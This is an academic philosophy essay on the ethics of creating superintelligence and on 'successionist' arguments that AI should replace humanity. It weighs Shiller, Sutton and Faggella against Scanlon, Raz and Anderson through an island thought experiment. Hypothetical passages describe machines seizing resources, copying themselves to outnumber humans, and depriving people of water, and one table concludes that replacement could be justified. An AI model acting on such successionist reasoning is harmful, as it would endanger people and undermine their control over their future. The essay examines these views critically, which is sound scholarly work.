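Frick's argument remains controversial. McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, argues that causing someone to exist with a good life benefits her, and that there is a moral reason to confer this benefit. The benefit is noncomparative, because if she had never existed she would not have been worse off. McMahan acknowledges that it is hard to know how to weigh such benefits against comparable benefits to people who exist anyway. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

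Another essay, *Against conditional beneficence*, objects that Frick seems to run together two distinctions when he speaks of "state-regarding" reasons. He first uses the term for reasons to cause valuable things to exist, and later uses it in explaining whether well-being matters for its own sake or because people do. The difference is important because someone could agree with Frick and Anderson that Ann's happiness matters only because Ann matters, and still think we have reason to create more people like Ann. To rule this out, Frick needs the further claim that people matter only in ways that depend on their existing.

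In a footnote, Frick mentions a view between McMahan's and his own, a version of the asymmetry that applies only to lives up to a certain level of well-being. Above that level, the goodness of a person's life would give some reason to create her. Frick does not adopt this version, but says that his defence could be modified to fit it. If a superintelligence could enjoy a life far better than any human life, this version might allow a reason to create it where the full asymmetry does not.

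In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, from permitting reasons, which can help make an act acceptable but which we can ignore without doing wrong. Pummer thinks that the suffering in a future life is a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it is only a permitting reason to create it. This would explain why parents may have children although every life includes some pain, and why people who prefer not to have children do nothing wrong.

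Even if Frick is right about well-being, excellence may be different. Knowledge and beauty are not on his long list of values that we have no reason to promote by creating people. Schubert died at thirty-one, and music lovers regret the works he did not live to write. Some of this regret is sorrow for Schubert, but some is a wish that there were more of the music, and that wish does not seem to depend on anyone having been deprived. The parallel with happiness therefore fails, because people do seem able to regret beauty that nobody created, even if it makes no sense to deplore the absence of happiness when no one exists to have it.

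Frick himself accepts that some things, such as works of art and humanity, are valuable for their own sake without being anyone's well-being. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he holds that the appropriate response to humanity's value is to try to sustain it. People can do this only by having children, so his theory allows that humanity as a whole has a reason to create new people. But this is a reason to keep a valuable thing going, much like the reason to repair a cathedral, and it does not give comparable support for starting something new.

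The thesis also discusses James Lenman, who thinks that it does not matter whether humanity ends sooner or later, apart from our own interests and those of the next few generations. Lenman compares humanity with the white rhino, and doubts that it matters how many white rhinos are alive at any one time, since the species exists whether there are more or fewer. Frick rejects Lenman's conclusion about extinction, but agrees that having more people alive at once would not be significantly better. So a person can treasure a species, and even work to save it, without thinking that every additional member makes the world better.

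### Wanting what does not exist yet

The best case for the third premise starts from what it means to love something good. Moore often wrote as if love meant admiring or taking pleasure in goods that another person already has. Hurka thinks this is too narrow, and finds similar value in desires for goods that do not yet exist and "perhaps especially, in active efforts to help produce them". In *Value Theory*, Hurka adds that even philosophers who think goodness cannot be analysed usually agree that people have reason to desire what is good.

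For artists and scientists, it seems artificial to separate valuing a thing from wanting more of it. Imagine a number theorist who admires every famous proof in her subject but does not care whether anyone ever proves anything new. She attends no seminars and ignores a student's promising idea. Her colleagues would probably say that she loves the history of mathematics rather than mathematics itself. Similarly, a composer who loves sonatas usually wants to write one, out of the same love that leads him to study old ones.

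The argument is weaker if it is meant to apply to everyone. A retired teacher can love sonatas and spend her evenings listening to the ones she knows. It would be odd for her to prefer that nobody ever write another, but she need not commission one. The number theorist seems deficient because research is her work and she could contribute to it. The number theorist's example therefore supports a reason to create for people who take part in a practice, which Raz would also accept. To extend that reason to the teacher, a defender of promotion has to appeal to the value of the new work itself rather than to what loving music involves.

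Hurka's own example has another limit. When he says that love includes wanting goods that do not yet exist, he is talking about friends who want new knowledge or happiness in each other's lives. Velleman agrees that love tends to include wants of this kind. He describes wanting his adolescent sons to find goals of their own, and then being surprised to find himself cheering at lacrosse and applauding Morris dancing because his sons had chosen them. But a father who wants his son to become a better lacrosse player does not thereby want another, more athletic son. So the fact that love makes us want future goods for the people we love does not show that it makes us want to create new people who would have them.

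Whether the third premise supports creating a superintelligence therefore depends partly on what the superintelligence would be like. If it would be like a sonata, with no interests of its own, the engineers who want to build it resemble composers. They might love the problem of designing an intelligent system and reasonably want to see a solution. If it would be more like a child, Velleman's and Frick's arguments apply, and its makers would have to consider how to treat it well. People's admiration for it would not show which it is, because people can admire the design of a clock as well as the mind of a friend. Velleman says that he loved his poodle as though a person were looking back at him, though in clear-headed moments he did not believe one was.

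A superintelligence could also be like both a person and a work of art. If Marta and Paul had their daughter, she would be a person, and her performances would be works of art. A music lover could have some reason to want those performances to exist, even if that reason is not the kind that could make it wrong for the couple to remain childless. Similarly, mathematicians who look forward to a superintelligence's theorems may be looking forward to new mathematics. If so, their reason would apply equally to a large research institute that could prove the same theorems, so it does not come from admiring the machine.

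### How much more excellence would a promoter want?

Someone who accepts the teleological account still has to say how the excellence of different beings combines. Hurka describes several possibilities, including adding up the value in every life and taking the average. On a third view, which he attributes to Nietzsche, the value of a society depends mainly or only on its few most excellent members. Suppose that 100 people each have an excellence of 10, that a superintelligence would have an excellence of 1,000, and that its makers could also build a second, identical one. For simplicity, assume that only the single most excellent being counts on the third view.

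| What counts | Before | After one superintelligence | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total excellence | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Average excellence | 10 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| The most excellent being | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three views favour building the first machine. If the total amount of excellence matters, there is an equally strong reason to build the second machine, and every one after it. If only the excellence of the best being matters, the second machine adds nothing. So a philosopher could think that we should respond to excellence only by promoting it, and still see no reason to create more of it once the best example exists.

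These views also differ on the value of adding people. The additive view implies a strong duty to have children, but Hurka notes that many philosophers reject such a duty. Some of them deny that adding people makes the world better at all, while others think it makes the world only a little better. The averaging view implies that adding a happy and talented person makes the world worse if she falls even slightly below the average. Anyone who applies the third premise to superintelligence should be willing to apply it to children, and none of the simple versions gives an obviously acceptable answer in both cases.

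### How strong a reason, and for whom

On the teleological account, if the existence of a superintelligence would be good in itself, everyone has a reason to help bring it about. The strength of this reason depends on how much value the machine would add, which could be very large on the figures above. If that value is agent-neutral, as Moore thought all value was, a farmer with no interest in computers has as much reason to want the machine as an engineer does. If it is agent-relative, the reason could be stronger for some people than for others. In either case, the reason must be weighed against every other good that people could promote, including the good of people who already exist.

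Scanlon allows some reasons to promote friendship and science, so he could accept that scientists have some reason, though a weaker one, to build an excellent machine. The reason he gives parents to raise brave children is less relevant, because it is a reason to produce an excellence in children they already have. On the buck-passing account, the scientists would still have to say which of the machine's properties provide the reason, since to say it would be excellent is only to say that it would have such properties. If they answer that it would extend our understanding of numbers, the reason belongs mainly to people who have some concern for that understanding.

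Raz would treat building the machine as one way of engaging with value, much like writing a novel, which is open to people it attracts and optional for everyone else. His theory also suggests a less familiar reason to build it. He thought that valuable things have little point if nobody can appreciate them. Some theorems may be so long and intricate that no human could ever grasp their beauty, but a superintelligence might be able to. That would be a reason to create one, much as a love of poetry is a reason to teach people to read. People could still ignore this reason without disrespect, and it would apply only if the machine could really value things and not merely process them.

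Anderson leaves the least room for a reason based on excellence alone. On her view, the value of a state of affairs usually depends on the people or things it involves. Before a superintelligence exists, it is not there to be cared about, so a reason to create it would normally come from concern for something else, such as patients it might help or a science its makers love. Anderson would also ask what attitude the act expresses. If Marta and Paul had a daughter solely so that the world could have another great violinist, they would be treating her as a means of producing music. Their daughter might reasonably wonder how they would have felt about her if she had been tone-deaf.

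## Could the excellence of superintelligence justify replacing humanity?

If Marta and Paul had a reason to bring a great violinist into the world, it would not be a reason to evict their neighbours to give her somewhere to practise. Likewise, a reason to create a superintelligence is not by itself a reason to let it take humanity's place. Successionists, who would accept or welcome this, need a further argument. They have offered several, most of which rely on something besides excellence.

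### What successionists claim

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, considers a time when people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently. At that point, he argues, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He assumes that engineers will be able to build conscious minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, but without failings such as cruelty and ageing. Because land, energy and materials are limited, every human life would then use resources that could have supported a better artificial one.

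Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He defends it by comparison with climate change. Most people think it wrong to heat the planet for our own economic gain, although the people who suffer from it will owe their existence to our decision. Shiller can find no good reason to accept this judgment but reject his premise. So although he expects artificial creatures to be wise and creative, his argument in their favour rests on the claim that their lives would go well.

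The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, argues that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable. He gave four reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025: nobody runs the world as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will go on to build superintelligence, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. Even if all four claims are true, they do not show that succession would be good, and Sutton agreed that it could turn out well or badly.

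Sutton still encourages people to welcome it, recommending "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*. Inevitability alone is no reason for pride, since nobody is proud that the sun will burn out. His reason seems to be the achievement of understanding intelligence well enough to design it, which he ranks with the formation of stars and the origin of life. That is an argument from excellence, but it supports pride in the research, which people could feel just as much if they and the machines shared the world.

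The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella relies more directly on excellence. According to a 2025 news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He calls this a worthy successor. The journalist Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium Faggella held in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella combined excellence with welfare when he compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry it further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine.

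In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) takes Faggella to mean that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held a similar view but now rejects it. He grants that there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. But the duty does not follow from that, just as a chess teacher has no duty to give up chess when her pupil overtakes her.

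Faggella's definition also concerns who controls the future, and a superintelligence could control it while people went on living. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of this kind leave little room for human self-determination. That is a serious objection to giving up control, but a world where AI governs people is still different from one without people.

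Superintelligences could replace humanity in different ways. Suppose 1,000 people live on an island whose land and electricity could instead support far more superintelligences. One of the islanders, Ines, grows vegetables and teaches at the school. A company could kill or evict the islanders to make room for its machines. The islanders could freely decide to have no children and leave the island to the machines. Or the machines could already be on the island and need the same electricity as Ines. Scanlon, Raz and Anderson do not discuss such cases in their main books on value, so any verdict on the island is an application of their theories, not their own claim.

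### Killing or evicting people to make room

Neither Shiller nor Sutton defends the company. Shiller rules out forcing extinction on people, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. However, Shiller's principle does not explain why force is wrong. On that principle, we should benefit future generations when we would lose *comparatively* little, and the deaths of 1,000 people might be a small loss compared with millions of excellent lives. To rule out the company's plan, he needs a further claim about what people may do to Ines.

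According to Scanlon's theory of right and wrong, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, that is, they must concern someone's well-being, claims or status. Impersonal value does not consist in anyone's interests or claims, so it cannot be a ground for rejection. Scanlon accepts that we may have strong reasons not to flood the Grand Canyon, and that flooding it might be wrong in a broad sense. But he denies that a person who destroys an ancient tree thereby wrongs anybody.

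Ines could reasonably reject a principle that let companies kill people to make room for excellent machines, because she would lose her life under it. The company could not reply that the machines would prove beautiful theorems, since the beauty of a theorem is an impersonal value. It could not object on behalf of the machines either, because if it never builds them, nobody has lost anything. It might propose that cleverer beings should count for more. Scanlon thinks people can reasonably reject a principle that gives others a privileged status without justification, and Ines could say that skill at mathematics does not justify that status.

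The company might appeal instead to the millions of people who would enjoy reading about the discoveries. Scanlon imagines that Jones, a television station worker, is trapped under equipment that gives him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as serious as his. By the same reasoning, no number of delighted readers could justify killing Ines. The case would be harder if the discoveries would save lives, but the company would then be appealing to what its machines can do for people, not to the machines' excellence.

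Impersonal values have an indirect role in Scanlon's theory. People have personal reasons to live in ways that recognise what is valuable, so a mathematician could object to a principle that forbade anyone to build a thinking machine. Adams asks why impersonal values should not enter the theory in this way with their full force. If he votes to tax his neighbours to save a rainforest because the extinction of its species would be terrible in itself, he thinks that reason does a reasonable job of justifying his vote to them.

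If Adams is right, a great enough excellence could justify asking the islanders for some sacrifices. They might have to pay a tax towards the machines, or perhaps sell a field at a fair price, as governments make landowners do for a national park. But Adams does not think impersonal values give us good reason to act ruthlessly. Taking Ines's home and livelihood without her consent would be much closer to the killing than to the tax, because it would destroy most of what her life is built around.

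Raz's theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Ines is a valuer, so everyone must respect her, whereas engaging with an excellent thing is usually optional. It would therefore be wrong for the company's directors to kill her, though they would be free to lose interest in superintelligence and do something else. Raz also thought that the duty not to kill someone does not depend on how well her life is going, so the directors could not justify killing Ines by arguing that the machines would live better than she does.

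A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who says what determines value must accept that replacing humans might be optimal. This follows if knowing what is valuable means only knowing what there should be more of. On Raz's theory, the capacity that makes Ines valuable also makes it wrong to destroy her. Discovering a better valuer would not change how anyone should treat her, just as discovering a better sonata would not give Walter a reason to burn his.

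Anderson would ask what attitude the company's plan expresses toward the islanders. A dealer may sensibly exchange a minor painting for a better one, because he values his stock as examples of good painting. The company treats the islanders the same way, as examples of intelligence that it can exchange for finer ones, so on Anderson's theory it fails to value them as people, whatever it feels about them. Faggella's comparison with a torch has the same fault. A torch matters only for the flame it carries, so any torch will do, whereas on Anderson's view Ines's experiences matter because Ines herself matters.

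All three theories can allow that something could justify killing Ines. Raz expressly denied that reasons of respect always prevail. A successionist could therefore argue that a large enough gain would justify the killing, and the possible gain has no obvious limit. Suppose killing an islander counts as a loss of 1 million and each artificial life adds 100. Killing all 1,000 islanders would be a loss of 1 billion, which ten million artificial lives would match. If each killing counted for more, the company would only need more machines, and it might one day be able to fill other planets with them.

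But people who would override a constraint usually want to avert a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. If the company abandons its plan, nobody dies or suffers. A defender of the constraint can say that it gives way only to prevent terrible losses to someone, never just to obtain a gain. A successionist could answer that many people regard human extinction as a catastrophe even if it is painless, partly because of the good lives that would never be lived. If losing that future is a catastrophe, missing a much better one might be too. A defender could reply, as Frick's view suggests, that we have more reason to sustain humanity than to start something new. Without a distinction like this between losses and missed gains, a constraint with a limit protects Ines only until the company's plans become large enough.

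### Dwindling by choice

Shiller's own proposal involves no killing. He imagines that people might raise artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the last. He does not want to stop anyone from having human children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong for people to refuse to replace themselves. He says only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

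Suppose the islanders agree with him. Some adopt artificial children and others choose to have none, and after eighty years the last human dies in comfort. Respect for living people gives little reason to object, because nobody has killed or robbed anyone, and requiring women to bear children to prevent this would clearly fail to respect them.

It is hard to condemn the islanders on Scanlon's theory too. His list of things that many people think valuable apart from anyone's claims includes the survival of a species, "our own or some other". The survival of humanity as such is therefore an impersonal value, like the canyon. The rule that kept the machines' excellence from counting against Ines applies here too, so humanity's survival cannot show that childless islanders wrong anyone. There may still be a serious reason not to let humanity end, and letting it end could even be wrong in a broad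 sense, but the islanders would not owe its survival to one another.

Some individuals could object on their own behalf. Elderly islanders might have nobody to look after them, and Ines might want to bring up a daughter among other human children. In response to worries about loneliness, Shiller says that the last humans would have the company of their artificial offspring. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. That might satisfy an islander who wants someone to carry on her work. It would help Ines less, since she wants human playmates for her daughter, though she could not reasonably demand that her neighbours have children to provide them.

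She could reasonably demand that they leave her a real choice. If the company bought up the family houses and closed the school, couples might decide not to have children, without anyone forcing them, because raising a child had become much more expensive. Whether humanity had dwindled freely would then depend on how it became so expensive, as well as on what couples signed or said.

On Raz's theory, everyone also has reason to preserve the islanders' songs, stories and jokes. But respect does not require anyone to take them up, any more than it requires Walter to learn the piano. If the machines could appreciate the songs and wanted to sing them, the songs might even fare better with them than with human teenagers who found them boring.

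A stronger objection must start from the value of humanity itself. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) contend that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers another basis for the objection, since he thought we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. These views explain why the islanders might have a reason to continue their community that artificial children could not satisfy. They do not show how much any particular couple should give up for it. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves also consider creating successors in case some disaster makes extinction unavoidable.

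Shiller considers a related objection, that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that designers could produce more varied creatures with the same resources, and that we could in any case keep a token number of people in small communities. This makes sense as a way of promoting diversity, and it might also satisfy someone who cares only that the species survives. Anderson would presumably find keeping a token number an odd way to value people, since someone who kept Ines alive as a sample would be preserving her for the sake of a collection.

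Anderson's theory also distinguishes between couples who make the same choice for different reasons. One couple has no children because both partners want to travel, which expresses no attitude towards humanity. Another would have liked a child but decides that any human child would be an inferior product. This couple seems to have a mistaken idea of what would make a child worth loving. Shiller could fairly reply that his proposal expresses concern for whoever will live in the future, not contempt for humans, just as parents who take folic acid to prevent a birth defect do not despise children who have one.

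Shiller's premise is easier to resist. He infers that we should make the future much better from the judgement that we should not make it much worse. But causing climate change may be wrong because it exposes people to famine and flooding, which nobody should have to endure. That explanation gives us a reason to ensure that whoever lives after us has a decent life, but no reason to replace people who would have decent lives with creatures who would have splendid ones. Shiller also argues that unless benefits can offset harms, almost every policy with distant effects would be forbidden. This shows that benefits to future people must count for something, but not that they always count as much as harms. A critic who argues this way still has to say how good a life must be to be decent, and Shiller thinks our lives are further from the best possible than we usually notice.

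### Sharing the world with superintelligences

Now suppose the company built its machines years ago on an empty part of the island. They are conscious, and they care about their work and one another. A storm damages the power station, and the remaining electricity can run either the plant that makes the islanders' drinking water or the servers the machines run on. No boat will arrive in time, and once a server stops, nobody can restore the mind that was running on it.

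If the machines can recognise and respond to value, respect no longer favours only one side. They are valuers in Raz's sense, and he would have no obvious reason to treat them as less than people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. A defender of respect could agree, but because the machines can value things, not because they are powerful. If they were brilliant but could not value or feel anything, the islanders could turn them off. The machines would then be more like Walter's manuscript, which he was right to burn to save a freezing child.

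Among beings who have claims, superior intellect gives nobody a larger share. Scanlon's theory would exclude the loss of future theorems from the machines' complaint, just as it excluded the theorems' beauty from the company's. But the machines might have more to lose in other ways. If Ines can expect forty more years and a machine can expect ten thousand happy ones, its personal objection to being turned off may be stronger than hers to dying of thirst. Scanlon accepts well-being as one basis for such objections, though not the only one. Raz's duty not to kill protects them both equally, but it does not determine whom to rescue when there is too little electricity for everyone.

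A further difficulty is that machines may outnumber humans. If a lifeboat can reach either two people on one island or five on another, Scanlon thinks we should save the five. He now holds that each person has an equal claim, but that the greater number of claims can make it unreasonable for the two to object. If the island has 1,000 humans and 100,000 machines, and all would otherwise die, this reasoning favours saving the machines. The machines might also be able to increase their number by copying themselves in an afternoon.

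Ines could reject a principle that allowed anyone to win scarce resources by making copies, since it would reward whoever copied fastest. Her objection is less persuasive once the copies exist, since they did not ask to be made, but it is a better reason for the company to limit their number beforehand, just as a couple should consider whether they can feed twelve children before having them. So people who want to protect humanity by appealing to respect have a reason to settle these questions before creating superintelligences with claims of their own.

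Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks humans would die out even if superior beings were created to live alongside them, as some people hope, because humans would keep using resources that the new beings could put to purposes they considered better. Sutton is more hopeful. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that humans and AI could both flourish through "decentralized cooperation". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that power flows to the most intelligent, since powerful beings often have little need to cooperate with weak ones.

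A theory of respect cannot settle these disagreements about what superintelligences would do, but it applies to the machines as well as to the islanders. If the machines could recognise reasons, they would have reason to respect Ines, and they would wrong her if they cut off her water so that they could think faster. Sutton warned Patel against the feeling that because humans were here first, things should always go well for them. His warning is a good answer to an islander who claims every future power station for human use, but a poor one to Ines, who is asking for enough water to live.

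### How a promoter can oppose replacement

A person can reject replacement without accepting Scanlon's, Raz's or Anderson's views about respect. Someone who thinks that value calls only for promotion must still count everything that would be lost with the islanders, including their friendships, unfinished projects and future enjoyment. If she accepts agent-relative value, she might also give these goods extra weight from a human point of view, just as Ruth can give extra weight to Leo's happiness on Hurka's account. Shiller suspects that attachment to our species is a bias like attachment to our race or sex. Hurka's account avoids part of this charge because Ruth's tie to Leo depends on what they have done for each other, not on his species. But most islanders have no such history with most of humanity.

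A promoter can also doubt that intelligence is good in itself. If we apply Moore's test and imagine a universe containing only an unconscious machine that proves theorems forever, we would struggle to see much good in it. Several successionists seem to accept this. Shiller assumes that artificial creatures will be conscious, and Faggella subtitles *Martin Rees*, his interview with the British cosmologist, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Even consciousness may not be enough. When Sutton suggested that we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would willingly hand power to a future generation of them.

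Uncertainty gives the promoter another reason for caution, because extinction is irreversible. Suppose humanity's continued existence is worth 100, and a population of machines that replaced it would be worth 500 if they were conscious and nothing if they were not. Instead of replacing humanity immediately, the promoter could wait fifty years, which would lose 10 units of value. By then scientists would know whether the machines were conscious, and the promoter could replace humanity only if they were.

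| Probability that the machines are conscious | Replace humanity now | Never replace it | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 100 | 290 |
| 0.99 | 495 | 100 | 486 |

At a probability of 0.5, replacing humanity at once has a higher expected value than never doing so, but waiting is better than either. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the probability rises above 0.9. On these figures, a promoter who had opposed replacement only because she doubted that the machines were conscious would then have to support it, whether or not Ines agreed.
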